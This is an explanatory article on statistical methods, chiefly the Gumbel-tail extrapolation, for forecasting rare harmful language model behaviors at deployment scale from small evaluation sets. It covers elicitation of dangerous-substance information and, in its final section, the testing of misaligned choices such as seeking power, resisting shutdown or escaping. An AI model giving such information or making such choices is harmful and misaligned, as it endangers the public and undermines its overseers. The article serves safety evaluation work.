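# Forecasting rare language model behaviors at deployment scale from small test samples

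## Why a clean test says little about millions of uses

Forecasting rare language model behaviors means estimating how often a language model, a system that writes text in reply to an input, will do something too rare for ordinary testing to catch, such as giving usable instructions for a poison or deleting a user's files without permission. Developers look for such behaviors before release by giving the model a set of queries and checking the responses. A query here means one input, together with any standing instructions from the developer (the system prompt) and any earlier conversation. A judge, usually a second language model, classifies each response by whether it shows the behavior.

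A model is tested on far fewer queries than it will answer in use. Anthropic's research summary *Forecasting rare language model behaviors* contrasts evaluations of thousands of examples with models that might process billions of queries every day. The evaluation set is the m queries tested before release, and the deployment is the n queries the model answers in use. A behavior that occurs once in a million responses will almost certainly not appear when m is 1,000, but it will appear about a thousand times when n is a billion.

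Researchers have proposed several methods to address this problem. Some fit a curve to the most dangerous test queries and extend it. Others track how attack success grows with the number of attempts, sample from a deliberately less safe version of the model, or replay real conversations through a new model before release. Judging any of these forecasts takes some basic statistics.

### One query, many possible responses

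A language model can refuse a harmful request once and answer the same request the next time, because it normally generates text by random sampling. It computes probabilities for the next token (a word or piece of a word), draws one token according to those probabilities, and repeats. A setting called temperature controls how random the draws are; at temperature zero, the model always takes the most probable token.

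Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, gave 876 harmful requests to four openly available models, 20 times each, across four temperatures and five random seeds (the numbers that initialize the random draws). Depending on the model, the judge's verdict of refusal, partial answer or full compliance changed at least once for 18 to 28% of the requests. Changing the temperature caused some of this variation, but with temperature held at 1.0, changing only the seed still flipped the verdict for 12.6% to 23.6% of requests. Even at temperature zero, about 5 to 12% flipped. Larsen attributes this to floating-point variation in the hardware and to inconsistency in the judge, so not every flip reflects a change in the model's response. But 20 draws will nearly always miss a response that occurs once in a thousand times, so a request that was refused every time in this experiment may still sometimes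 work. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, report queries for which harmful responses appear only after 10,000 or more samples.

The useful quantity is the elicitation probability. For a fixed query x and a behavior B,

p(x) = the probability that one randomly sampled response to x shows B.

A query with p(x) = 0.002 produces the behavior in about two responses per thousand. A test that samples one response per query records only a yes or no, and for this query the result will nearly always be no. The value of p(x) depends on the whole setup, so a different temperature or a stricter judge gives a different value for the same query.

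Test results thus vary for two reasons. Queries differ from one another in p(x), and responses to any one query differ from draw to draw. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, separates the two with the law of total variance. For yes-or-no outcomes on m independently drawn queries, with K responses sampled for each, the variance of the average result is

[ Var(p) + (mean of p(1 − p)) / K ] / m.

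Raising K, the number of responses sampled per query, shrinks only the part of the variance that comes from random responses. The part that comes from the choice of queries, Var(p), shrinks only when the evaluator adds more queries. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calls these parts prediction noise and data noise, respectively, and finds that prediction noise is usually larger when comparing two models on the same ordinary benchmark questions. Repeated sampling therefore helps a lot in such comparisons, but it can be nearly useless for rare behaviors, as an invented example shows.

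Two models can have the same average failure rate in deployment, one response per million, and still give very different test results. In the "even" model, every query has a one-in-a-million chance of triggering the behavior. In the "lumpy" model, one query in a million always triggers it and the others never do. If an evaluator draws 1,000 queries and samples 10,000 responses to each, ten million in all, the even model will produce about ten failures, but the lumpy model has a 99.9% chance of producing none because the sample will almost certainly miss the queries that trigger the behavior.

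Published results do not always make clear whether the evaluator counted prompts or responses. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026), a study of tests that deliberately try to provoke harmful output, cites an example from the model card for Anthropic's Claude 2. Anthropic reported that 4 of 328 held-out prompts drew a response judged more harmful than a fixed refusal. But it had sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in total, and did not report how many of those were harmful. Readers therefore cannot use the rate per prompt to work out the rate per response, which is the rate users would encounter.

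### Three measures of risk

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, the Anthropic paper summarized above, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) named three ways to reduce a large set of elicitation probabilities to one number. Let p₁, p₂, …, pₙ be the elicitation probabilities of the n deployment queries.

Worst-query risk is the largest of them:

max(p₁, p₂, …, pₙ).

Behavior frequency is the share of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds a threshold τ that the evaluator chooses:

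P( p(x) > τ ), for a query x drawn at random.

Aggregate risk is the chance that at least one of the n queries, each answered once, produces the behavior:

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ).

These can rank models quite differently. Suppose three invented models each receive the same ten queries, and the evaluator sets the threshold at 0.2.

| Model | Elicitation probabilities | Worst-query risk | Behavior frequency | Aggregate risk |
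|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | one query at 0.60, nine at 0 | 0.60 | 10% | 60% |
| B | all ten at 0.10 | 0.10 | 0% | 65% |
| C | two queries at 0.25, eight at 0 | 0.25 | 20% | 44% |

Model A is the worst by worst-query risk, model C by behavior frequency and model B by aggregate risk. Moving the threshold to 0.05 would raise B's behavior frequency from 0% to 100% without any change in the model. The right measure depends on the threat. Worst-query risk suits an attacker who can find one good query and send it repeatedly. Aggregate risk fits better when thousands of people each ask once and any single failure would be a disaster. Behavior frequency measures the share of queries that routinely produce the behavior, and a larger deployment does not by itself raise it. The other two measures grow with the number of queries, n, so a figure for either means little unless n is reported too.

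Aggregate risk has a handy approximation. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the long product is close to exp(−(p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ)). With μ for the mean elicitation probability,

aggregate risk ≈ 1 − exp(−nμ).

The approximation gives 63% for model B, close to the true 65%. For model A it gives 45%, well below the true 60%, because 0.60 is too large for the approximation to be accurate. On a fixed list of queries, it always underestimates the true value.

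Aggregate risk is easier to calculate at deployment scale. If queries are drawn independently from one large population with mean elicitation probability μ, each use fails with probability μ, averaged over the possible queries. The chance of at least one failure in n uses is then exactly 1 − (1 − μ)ⁿ, which is very close to 1 − e^(−nμ) when μ is tiny. This depends only on μ and n, not on how elicitation probabilities are spread across queries. So the even and lumpy models have the same aggregate risk over a million queries, 63%, although the worst-query risk is one in a million for the even model and, more likely than not, 1 for the lumpy one.

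### What zero failures can rule out

Suppose an evaluator draws 1,000 independent queries from the population the model will face, samples one response to each, and sees no failures. If the true average failure rate is μ, the probability of this result is (1 − μ)¹⁰⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when μ is about 0.003. Any higher rate would produce at least one failure in more than 95% of such tests, so the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3 in 1,000.

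The general version is the rule of three, which puts the 95% upper bound on the rate at about 3/m after m clean independent tests. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is −2.996. Medicine has used the rule for decades. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended it in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* to surgeons reporting series of operations with no complications. Kaur applies the exact form of the bound to safety benchmarks. A clean result on the 520 harmful requests of AdvBench, a widely used set, gives an upper bound of 0.57%, or one in 174. With 2,100 items, the size of the largest suite in Kaur's audit, the bound is one in 701.

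The upper bound of 3 in 1,000 from 1,000 clean tests allows up to 30,000 failures in 10 million uses. This is a limit, not an estimate, and the test results are also consistent with zero failures. Lowering the bound to one in a million would take about 3 million clean tests, and would still allow ten failures in 10 million uses. Engineers who certify software ran into this problem long ago. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) cites Littlewood and Strigini's 1993 work for the point that demonstrating very small failure probabilities by testing takes very many trials.

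The same arithmetic gives the chance that an unsafe model passes. By Kaur's calculation, a model that fails once in 1,000 uses has a 59.4% chance of a clean run on 520 tests. At one failure in 10,000 the chance is 94.9%, and at one in 100,000 it is 99.5%. The second model would do ten times as much harm as the third, yet their chances of passing are nearly the same. Even 100,000 tests would miss the one-in-100,000 behavior 36.8% of the time. But a model that fails once in 100 uses has less than a 5% chance of a clean run on 299 tests, so a clean benchmark is real evidence against failures that frequent.

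The bound applies to the average rate μ and does not usefully limit worst-query risk. It also requires independent tests and test queries drawn from the same mix as the deployment queries. Benchmark authors often write many variations on a few templates, which makes the tests less independent. If prompts come in families of 25 with a correlation of 0.1 between outcomes within each family, a standard correction, which Kaur describes as a first-order heuristic, reduces the effective number of tests to about 29% of the nominal number. The 520 requests would then count as roughly 150 independent tests, and the upper bound would rise from 0.57% to about 2%.

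### Expected count and the chance of at least one

A one-in-a-million behavior has an expected count of nμ = 1 over a million independent uses, but the chance that it happens at all is 1 − exp(−1), or 63%. There is a 37% chance of no occurrence, a 37% chance of exactly one, and a 26% chance of two or more. The expected count is still one because the cases with two or more occurrences offset the cases with none.

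It is easy to confuse the expected number of harmful outputs, nμ, with the chance of at least one. In a footnote, Angell and colleagues approximate that chance by nμ, which gives 1 for a one-in-a-million rate over a million uses. The approximation works while nμ is well below 1. Over 10,000 uses, for example, the expected count is 0.01 and the chance of at least one harmful output is about 1%. It fails as nμ gets near 1, because a probability cannot exceed 1. At 3 million uses, the expected count is 3 and the chance of at least one harmful output is 95%, which is the rule of three in reverse. At 10 million uses, the expected count is 10 and the chance of no harmful outputs is about 1 in 22,000.

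Expected counts also don't show whether failures cluster. Suppose people send every query in batches of 100 identical copies, because they share prompts that seem to work, and one query in a million always triggers the behavior. A million uses then contain 10,000 distinct queries. The expected count is still 1, but there is a 1% chance of 100 failures and a 99% chance of none. If a single occurrence would be catastrophic, such as releasing a workable recipe for a nerve agent, this risk is far lower than the 63% chance of at least one failure when queries are independent. The average cost of failures whose losses add up, such as wrongly issued refunds, is the same in both cases.

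### Counting, measuring and extrapolating

Work on rare behaviors covers three tasks that need different evidence.

Developers can estimate a behavior's rate by counting if it occurs often enough in a sample of realistic queries. With k independent occurrences, the relative standard error of the estimated rate is about 1/√k, so 100 occurrences give an error of about 10%. For a behavior with a rate of one in 100,000, getting 100 occurrences takes about ten million responses. Li, Hays and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, describe a similar method by Williams and colleagues, which runs a candidate model on a stream of user interactions and estimates how often known failures occur. Li and colleagues instead bound the probability that the next output will contain a kind of failure nobody has seen yet. This bound helps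 a developer decide when to stop testing, but it doesn't estimate the rate of any particular behavior.

Even when an evaluator already has a query, its elicitation probability may be too small to measure by counting. If that probability is one in a million, collecting 100 occurrences by plain sampling would take about 100 million responses to that query. When the behavior is one exact piece of text, the evaluator can instead compute its probability from the model's token probabilities without sampling, as Jones and colleagues do in most of their experiments. For broader behaviors, Angell and colleagues use importance sampling. They draw responses from an altered model that misbehaves more often (the proposal model) and reweight each one by how likely the original model was to produce it.

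Extrapolation estimates how a model behaves on queries the evaluator does not have. It often depends on measurement, because forecasting how the largest elicitation probabilities grow requires accurate values for those in the evaluation set. But however accurate the measurements are, a one-in-a-million query will be absent from nearly every evaluation set of 1,000. A forecast that reaches that far has to assume how the extreme end, or tail, of the distribution continues past the last observed point. For the even model, it would be correct to assume that the same pattern continues. For the lumpy model, all 1,000 measured probabilities would almost certainly be exactly zero, and no curve fitted to them would reveal the query that always produces the failure.

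## Extrapolating the most dangerous query: the Gumbel-tail method

Jones and colleagues put elicitation probabilities on a suitable scale and plotted the most dangerous test queries against their rarity. The points often lay close to a straight line, so the researchers extended that line past the last measured point to the size of the deployment. They named this the Gumbel-tail method, after a distribution from the statistics of extremes.

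The method forecasts Q(n), the elicitation probability that one query in n reaches or exceeds. If one query in 100,000 has an elicitation probability of 0.02 or more, then Q(100,000) is 0.02. Jones and colleagues use Q(n) as their forecast of worst-query risk over n queries, because a deployment of that size should contain about one query with a probability that high or higher.

### Fitting and extending the line

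The method has five steps, all with natural logarithms.

1. Measure the elicitation probability p of each of the m queries in the evaluation set.
2. Convert each p to an elicitation score, −log(−log p).
3. Take the ten highest scores and estimate, for each, the share S of all queries that would score higher.
4. Fit a line, log S = a × score + b, through these ten points by ordinary least squares.
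5. Set S = 1/n, solve for the score, and convert the score back to a probability.

The double logarithm in step 2 turns p, which cannot exceed 1, into a score that grows without limit as p approaches 1. The inner part, −log p, measures how far a query is from producing the behavior every time. It is 13.8 for a one-in-a-million query, 4.6 at 1%, 0.69 at 50% and zero at certainty. Taking a second logarithm and flipping the sign turns the first three values into scores of −2.63, −1.53 and 0.37, so more dangerous queries get higher scores.

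A query with a measured p of zero has no usable score, which is a problem when the evaluator estimates p by counting. In their sampling experiments, Jones and colleagues drew 100 responses per query and increased this to 500 when fewer than ten queries had produced the behavior. Importance sampling can estimate p with less compute.

For step 3, the usual convention gives the highest of m scores a share of 1/(m + 1), the second highest 2/(m + 1), and so on. Jones and colleagues do not state their convention, but Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, found that this one matches the plot Jones and colleagues published. With 1,000 queries, the ten points run from about the top 0.1% to the top 1%. Ten points span only a factor of ten in rarity whatever the size of the evaluation set, so any estimate for rarer queries is extrapolated.

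Fewer queries lie above a higher score, so the slope a is negative. Setting S = 1/n gives

−log n = a × score + b,

and therefore

score at n = −(log n + b) / a.

The paper's printed formula has log n − b where it should have log n + b. Schwarzer and Niekum give the correct version. Converting back to a probability, Q(n) = exp(−exp(−score)), or equivalently

−log Q(n) = e^(b/a) × n^(1/a).

This is a power law. Each tenfold increase in n multiplies −log Q(n) by the same factor, 10^(1/a), which is always below 1.

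### A worked forecast

Suppose an evaluator measures 1,000 queries and finds an elicitation probability of one in a million at the top 1% and one in 10,000 at the top 0.1%. A real fit would use the ten highest scores, but two points determine a line. Between these two points, −log p falls by a third, from 13.8 to 9.2. The slope a is about −5.68 and the intercept b is about −19.5. If the linear trend continues, −log p will shrink by another third with every further tenfold increase in n.

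| Number of queries, n | −log Q(n) | Q(n) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | 13.8 | 0.000001 |
| 1,000 (measured) | 9.21 | 0.0001 |
| 10,000 | 6.14 | 0.002 |
| 100,000 | 4.09 | 0.017 |
| 1 million | 2.73 | 0.065 |
| 1 billion | 0.81 | 0.45 |

The evaluator therefore forecasts that a deployment of a billion queries will contain one that works nearly half the time, even though no query in the evaluation set works more than about once in 10,000 tries. The misprint matters because, with these values of a and b, the printed formula gives 0.99 for the top-0.1% query, which the evaluator measured at 0.0001.

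The largest p among n random queries is itself random, so even an evaluator who knew Q(n) exactly could not predict it with certainty. Angell and colleagues write the chance that at least one of n unseen queries exceeds a threshold τ as 1 − P(p ≤ τ)ⁿ. When τ is Q(n), this chance is about 63%, so the actual maximum exceeds Q(n) more often than not, and it can do so by a lot. Even if the line in the example were exactly right, the largest p among 100,000 queries would fall between 0.007 and 0.088 in nine deployments out of ten.

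### Why the tail might be straight

The mathematical argument for the line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima and minima. Engineers use it to estimate the size of a once-a-century flood from a shorter river record. Its central theorem, the analogue for maxima of the central limit theorem for averages, concerns the largest of N independent draws from one distribution. If the distribution of this maximum, suitably rescaled, converges as N grows, the limit must belong to one of three families.

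- The Fréchet family arises from heavy tails, where the chance of exceeding a level falls only as a power of that level. Models of wealth often have such tails.
- The Gumbel family arises from tails that fall off exponentially or somewhat faster, including the normal distribution, and from a few that fall more slowly, such as the lognormal.
- The Weibull family arises from many distributions with a hard upper limit, such as a number drawn uniformly between 0 and 1.

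Statisticians often describe all three with one number, the shape parameter ξ, which is positive for Fréchet, zero for Gumbel and negative for Weibull.

If the maximum score follows a Gumbel distribution, the probability that it is at most x is exp(−ε), where ε = e^(−(x − c)/β), c sets the location and β sets the spread. The probability that it exceeds x is 1 − exp(−ε), which is very close to ε when ε is small. The logarithm of that probability is then −(x − c)/β, a straight line in x with slope −1/β. The logarithm of S(x), the share of individual scores above x, also follows a straight line. This is because the chance that all N scores fall below x is about exp(−N × S(x)), which can match the Gumbel formula only if S(x) falls exponentially.

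None of this explains why language models should belong to the Gumbel family rather than one of the other two. Jones and colleagues support that choice with an analogy. Research on training has found that a model's average loss, which is the −log probability it assigns to the correct text, falls as a power law in the amount of computing or data. They suggest that searching for the worst of n queries is also a kind of optimization, with each extra query acting like an extra training step. If the analogy holds, −log of the largest elicitation probability should also fall as a power law in n, which is the law the method fits.

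The analogy is suggestive, but I don't expect it to persuade a skeptic by itself. Training changes the model's weights to lower the loss, whereas drawing more queries leaves the model unchanged and only gives more chances to find a dangerous one. Jones and colleagues call the argument intuition and rely on the general theorem for support. But the theorem allows all three families and applies only if a limit exists, so the case for the Gumbel has to come from measurements on actual models.

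Membership of the Gumbel family would not be enough for the forecast, which also needs log S to fall along a straight line from the top 0.1% to one query in n. If the scores follow a normal distribution, their maximum approaches a Gumbel, but log S bends downward, roughly with the square of the score. The theorem guarantees only that short stretches of the curve look straight. Schwarzer and Niekum list straightness over the full range as a separate assumption and point out that it fails for normal, lognormal, heavy-tailed and bounded scores.

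Changing the scale, as well as the cutoff, can make the same responses appear to have a heavy tail, a bounded one or one close to a Gumbel. In *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile*, Zhou (2026) gave 30,000 prompts to each of four open models and had a classifier rate the toxicity of every response from 0 to 1. The top 5% of these raw ratings gave shape estimates between 0.91 and 1.21, which would mean very heavy tails. For one model, Mistral-Nemo, the top 1% gave −1.01, because many ratings were clustered near the upper limit of 1. Zhou then converted the ratings to log-odds, which have no upper limit, and all four estimates for the top 1% fell between −0.18 and zero, close to the Gumbel value. For two of the models, though, the 95% interval was entirely below zero, which indicates a bounded tail. These were ratings of single responses, not elicitation probabilities, so they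 don't settle the shape of the tail that Jones and colleagues study.

### How much the slope matters

In the worked example, −log p shrank by a factor of 0.67 for each tenfold increase in n. If the true factor were between 0.60 and 0.73, and the measured value at the top 0.1% stayed fixed, the forecast would range from 0.007 (with 0.73) to 0.036 (with 0.60) for 100,000 queries, and from 0.25 to 0.65 for a billion. The relative range is narrower at a billion only because probabilities cannot exceed 1.

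A fit to ten points can easily be off by this much. Gabaix and Ibragimov (2009), in *RANK-1/2*, studied the same regression in economics, where researchers plot the logarithm of a city's rank against the logarithm of its size. They showed that the standard error of the slope is about √(2/k) times the slope, where k is the number of points. With ten points that is 45%. The formula is meant for large k, so it is only a rough guide here, but the factors 0.60 and 0.73 correspond to slopes 21% shallower and 29% steeper than the one in the example, both within one standard error. Moving the slope by a full standard error each way gives forecasts from 0.005 to 0.12 at 100,000 queries, and from 0.18 to 0.89 at a billion.

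The usual regression output understates this uncertainty. In simulations with 50 points and a true slope of 1 (ignoring the sign), Gabaix and Ibragimov found that the standard error from ordinary least squares averaged 0.024, while the estimated slopes had a standard deviation of 0.185. Because ranked data always descend in order, neighboring points share most of their errors, and the plot looks smoother than it would if the errors were independent. A close linear fit to the ten highest scores is therefore weak evidence that the slope is right.

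The slope is also biased. Gabaix and Ibragimov's leading correction implies that, with unshifted ranks, a slope fitted to ten points is about 13% too shallow, so the forecast is too high. In the example, this would turn a correct forecast of 0.017 at 100,000 queries into about 0.027. Schwarzer and Niekum also find that, if the tail is straight, the Gumbel-tail method fitted to ten points overpredicts on average, however far it extrapolates. Subtracting a half from each rank removes most of the bias, and Schwarzer and Niekum describe other adjustments that remove it completely. No adjustment removes the random error. Jones and colleagues give no uncertainty range for their forecasts and list adding one as future work.

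### When the tail bends

An error in the slope produces a forecast error that grows steadily with the distance extrapolated. Curvature in the tail can cause larger errors and is harder to detect. The table below continues the worked example with four tails that all pass through the same two measured points. The two with a nonzero ξ follow the generalized Pareto distribution, the standard curve for values above a high threshold, which here is set at the top 1%.

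| Tail of the scores | Q(100,000) | Q(1 billion) |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line (ξ = 0) | 0.017 | 0.45 |
| Normal distribution | 0.007 | 0.14 |
| Slightly bounded (ξ = −0.1) | 0.006 | 0.06 |
| Slightly heavy (ξ = 0.1) | 0.055 | 0.97 |

Ten scores are too few to distinguish these tails. The standard error of an estimated ξ near zero is about 1/√k by the formula Zhou uses, or 0.32 for ten points, which is more than three times the differences in the table. Zhou calculates that an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.1 in ξ between two models requires about 1,570 values above the threshold for each model. Testing whether a single tail's ξ differs from zero would take half as many.

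Zhou also shows how a small sample can mislead. In a pilot with 2,000 prompts, which left 100 values above the threshold, adding noise to one model's inputs seemed to raise ξ by 0.28. With 30,000 prompts, the difference shrank to 0.009. A standard goodness-of-fit test on the pilot data had not detected a problem.

Jones and colleagues also made forecasts with a log-normal baseline, which is close to the normal tail in the table. It treats the elicitation scores of all queries as normally distributed, which makes −log p lognormal. The evaluator computes the mean and standard deviation of all m scores, then the expected maximum of n draws from that normal distribution. If the scores really are normal, 1,000 queries are enough to estimate the standard deviation to within about 2%, so the baseline has far less random error than a line through ten points. But ordinary queries, most of them harmless,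 then determine the forecast for the most dangerous ones. The Gumbel-tail method leaves out the ordinary queries, which makes its forecasts noisier, but they were more accurate than the baseline's in most of the tests that Jones and colleagues ran.

Schwarzer and Niekum show that the straight-line forecast tends to overpredict when the tail is lighter than exponential and to underpredict when it is heavier. It can also underpredict badly when a rare kind of query, much more dangerous than the rest, appears in deployment but not in the evaluation set. They tested the method on real user prompts marked as toxic, taking p as the probability that the response begins with an offensive word. It underpredicted the worst case for all eleven models, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. The test covers one narrow behavior on prompts from a single dataset, but underprediction is the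 dangerous kind of error. It is also the opposite of the bias that the ten-point fit produces by itself.

In their summary for Anthropic's website, Jones and colleagues compare their extrapolation to taking a lake's temperature at a few shallow depths and predicting how cold it is further down. The comparison also illustrates how the extrapolation can fail. Many lakes in summer have a thermocline, a layer where the temperature drops sharply within a few meters, and readings taken above it don't show the drop.

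### Why every long forecast approaches 1

Wherever the ten points fall, the fitted law implies that the worst-query risk Q(n) approaches 1 as the number of queries n grows. Because the slope a is negative, n^(1/a) shrinks toward zero, and so does −log Q(n). In the worked example, Q(n) reaches 0.79 at a trillion queries and 0.93 at a thousand trillion. A different negative slope would change how quickly Q(n) rises, but not its limit.

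In real systems, the highest elicitation probability may well level off as the number of queries grows. Suppose a filter outside the model randomly blocks 70% of harmful responses, whatever the query. Then no query can have an elicitation probability above 0.3, even if the model always complies with it. The line in the example passes 0.3 at a little over 100 million queries, and every forecast beyond that point is too high. At a billion queries the forecast is 0.45, which is impossible for this system. A model that has only partly learned a recipe, and gets it wrong in most attempts, could have a ceiling for a similar reason.

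The evaluation set would not reveal the ceiling. Among queries with elicitation probabilities between one in a million and one in 10,000, the filter multiplies each probability by 0.3. This adds 1.2 to every −log p, a small change compared with values of 9 to 14, so the points still lie about as close to a straight line as before. A developer who knows about such a filter can forecast the model without it and multiply by 0.3 afterwards. If nobody knows about the ceiling, the only protection is to distrust forecasts far above the largest elicitation probability anyone has measured.

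### Behavior frequency and aggregate risk from the same line

To forecast behavior frequency, the evaluator uses the line in reverse, converting a threshold τ to a score and reading off the share of queries above that score. Jones and colleagues equivalently find the n at which Q(n) = τ and report 1/n. In the worked example, one query in 51,000 has an elicitation probability above 0.01, one in 2.6 million is above 0.1, and one in 2.4 billion is above 0.5.

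These frequencies are much more sensitive to the slope than worst-query risk is. With the factors 0.60 and 0.73, the forecast share of queries above 0.5 ranges from one in 116 million to one in 166 billion, a factor of about 1,400. The same two slopes changed the worst-query forecast at a billion queries by a factor of only 2.6. The line is steep, so a small change in the score corresponds to a large change in the share of queries above it. Jones and colleagues saw this with the log-normal baseline, whose moderate underestimates of the extreme quantiles led to extreme underestimates of behavior frequency.

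Estimating aggregate risk requires the whole distribution of elicitation probabilities, because many mildly risky queries can add up. Jones and colleagues simulate n queries. For each one, they draw a random number u between 0 and 1 and take the elicitation probability at that quantile. They use the measured values from the evaluation set when u is below 1 − 1/m, and the line when it is above. They then compute the aggregate risk from these n values.

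If the less dangerous queries in the worked example also follow the line, the mean elicitation probability is about 1.3 in a million. Aggregate risk is then 12% over 100,000 queries and 74% over a million, even though the worst single query in that million has a forecast elicitation probability of only 0.065. Jones and colleagues also found high aggregate risk in their experiments when no individual query reliably elicited the behavior. More than four fifths of the mean in this example comes from queries rarer than one in 1,000, a part of the distribution that the evaluator extrapolated and never measured.

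## How well the method predicted misuse and misaligned choices

To check a forecast, researchers need about as many queries as the forecasted deployment would receive. Jones and colleagues generated about 100,000 queries for each behavior in their main tests, made forecasts from small subsets, and compared those forecasts with results on the rest. They tested only Anthropic models, all from 2024.

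### Nineteen dangerous substances

In the misuse tests, the researchers checked whether models would give information about how to make or handle 19 dangerous substances, ten chemical and nine biological. For each substance, they generated 100,000 queries designed to elicit this information, using a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that Anthropic had tuned to help with any request. They removed queries that contained a keyword from the answer, because a real attacker would not know the keyword yet. They then measured elicitation probabilities for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base versions of both, from before Anthropic trained them to act as assistants.

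For worst-query risk and aggregate risk, the researchers wrote a short sentence with the relevant information about each substance and computed the probability that the model would respond to a query with exactly that sentence. Whole sentences have very low probabilities, so for behavior frequency they used the probability of the keyword alone, given the words before it in the sentence. This corresponds to an attacker who can write the beginning of the model's response.

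The evaluation sets had 100 to 1,000 queries, and the deployment sets for worst-query risk had 10,000 to 90,000. The researchers split the queries for each substance into as many separate pairs of evaluation and deployment sets as possible. This allows up to nine pairs with 1,000 evaluation queries and 10,000 deployment queries, but only one pair for deployments of 50,000 or more. Each comparison at those larger sizes therefore depends on a single draw of the deployment maximum, which varies a lot by chance.

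The table gives the average log errors, with the equivalent factor in brackets. The log-normal baseline is the simpler forecast that treats all elicitation scores as normally distributed.

| Misuse forecast | Gumbel-tail method | Log-normal baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk | 1.7 (50) | 2.4 (250) |
| Behavior frequency | 0.8 (6) | 3.7 (5,000) |
| Aggregate risk | 1.3 (20) | 2.5 (300) |

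### Mostly close, with some very large misses

The worst-query forecasts had an average log error of 1.7, or a factor of 50, even though 72% of them were within a factor of ten of the truth. The average was this high because some of the remaining forecasts were very far off. Even if every forecast in the 72% had been off by a full factor of ten, the other 28% would have needed an average log error of about 3.4, or a factor of 2,500, to bring the overall average to 1.7.

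Some of these misses may not matter in practice. A forecast of one in a trillion when the true probability is one in 100 million has a log error of 4, but the query is useless to an attacker either way. It would be a serious failure to forecast one in 10,000 when the true probability is one in two, even though the log error is slightly smaller. Most misses here were probably harmless, because the average absolute errors were all below 0.02. But these small errors don't show that the method was accurate, since always forecasting zero would also give a small absolute error when the true probabilities are tiny.

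The Gumbel-tail method's average log error fell from about 2.0 with 100 evaluation queries to about 1.3 with 1,000, while the baseline barely improved. Jones and colleagues write that both methods got worse as the deployment grew, but their numbers for the Gumbel-tail method don't clearly show this. With 100 evaluation queries, its error was 2.2 for deployments of 10,000 queries and 1.3 for deployments of 90,000. A longer extrapolation should not be easier, so the mix of cases probably changed. Removing the queries with keywords may have left some substances with too few queries for the largest deployments.

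In their summary for Anthropic's website, Jones and colleagues state that 86% of misuse forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000 were within a factor of ten, a higher success rate than 72%. The paper's introduction also gives the 86% figure, but its results section does not, and 900 is not among the evaluation sizes listed in that section. The nearest listed setting, 1,000 queries to 90,000, had one of the lowest average errors. The 72% figure is safer to quote because it covers every setting.

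Underestimating risk is more dangerous than overestimating it. The Gumbel-tail method underestimated worst-query risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the baseline, and its underestimates tended to be smaller. An unbiased method would underestimate about half the time, so the Gumbel-tail method was biased toward overestimating risk. Fitting a straight line through ten points tends to produce this bias.

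### Behavior frequency and aggregate risk

The behavior-frequency error of 0.8 is the lowest in the table, but the true frequencies could not vary much. Jones and colleagues made these forecasts only where fewer than one query in m exceeded the threshold. With about 100,000 queries per substance, the smallest nonzero share they could measure was about one in 100,000, so for m = 1,000 the true share had to lie between one in 100,000 and one in 1,000. Always guessing one in 10,000 would never be wrong by more than a factor of ten. If the true shares were evenly spread across that range on a log scale, this guess would have an average log error of 0.5, compared with 0.76 for the Gumbel-tail method.

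The constant guess relies on two facts a developer would not have: the size of the deployment and the certainty that at least one query exceeds the threshold. Even so, the comparison shows that an error of 0.8 is a modest achievement on this test. The log-normal baseline did much worse, with an error of 4.0 for m = 1,000. Its forecasts must usually have been far below one in 100,000, so a developer who trusted them would not have expected the behavior.

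Much of the Gumbel-tail error came from which evaluation queries happened to be drawn. Averaging the forecasts across 1,000 random evaluation sets for each substance reduced the log error from 0.80 to 0.38. A developer normally has only one evaluation set, so the relevant error is the 0.80 for individual forecasts.

For aggregate risk, the researchers simulated deployments of up to 500,000 uses by drawing repeatedly from the same pool of queries. The log error rose only from 1.1 at 10,000 uses to 1.4 at 500,000. But the pool gained no new queries, so the larger deployments did not test the forecast further into the tail.

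### Sampling whole responses

A smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku came closer to real misuse. Jones and colleagues sampled 100 or 500 responses to each query and counted how many contained the keyword anywhere. They used 10,000 queries and included only substances for which none of 100 initial queries had worked at least half the time. They describe the resulting plots as often roughly straight, though not for every substance.

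The worst-query forecasts had an average log error of 0.17, or a factor of 1.5. The average absolute error is given as 0.172 in the main text and 0.12 in the appendix, with no explanation for the difference. The researchers could not use the log-normal baseline because too many queries had produced no hits, so they compared their forecasts with the highest elicitation probability in the evaluation set, which is what a developer would have without a forecast. That baseline had an absolute error of 0.29 and a log error of 0.47, or a factor of three.

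These errors are far smaller than those for the fixed sentences, partly because there was less room for error. With 100 responses per query, the lowest measurable probability above zero is 1%, so the nonzero values span only a factor of 100. The deployments were also smaller, at 1,000 to 10,000 queries.

The most useful result is that the forecast exceeded 0.5 in 75% of the cases where no evaluation query had an elicitation probability above 0.5 but at least one deployment query did. Using the highest value in the evaluation set as the forecast would, by definition, have missed all of these cases. Jones and colleagues do not report the false-alarm rate, meaning how often the forecast exceeded 0.5 when the deployment maximum did not. Without it, a developer can't tell how much to trust a warning, since a method that always predicted 0.6 would catch every case.

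The keyword is also an imperfect test of harm, because a response can include it and still be wrong, too vague to use, or a refusal that names an ingredient.

### Power, shutdown and escape as multiple choice

The tests of misaligned choices involved no attacker. Developers often adapt one model to many jobs by writing different system prompts, and one of these prompts might make the model more willing to act against human interests. The researchers had the updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet write about 100,000 system prompts for assistants in 21 fields, such as sales and medicine, and in 15 tones. They then measured how the same model answered multiple-choice questions under each prompt.

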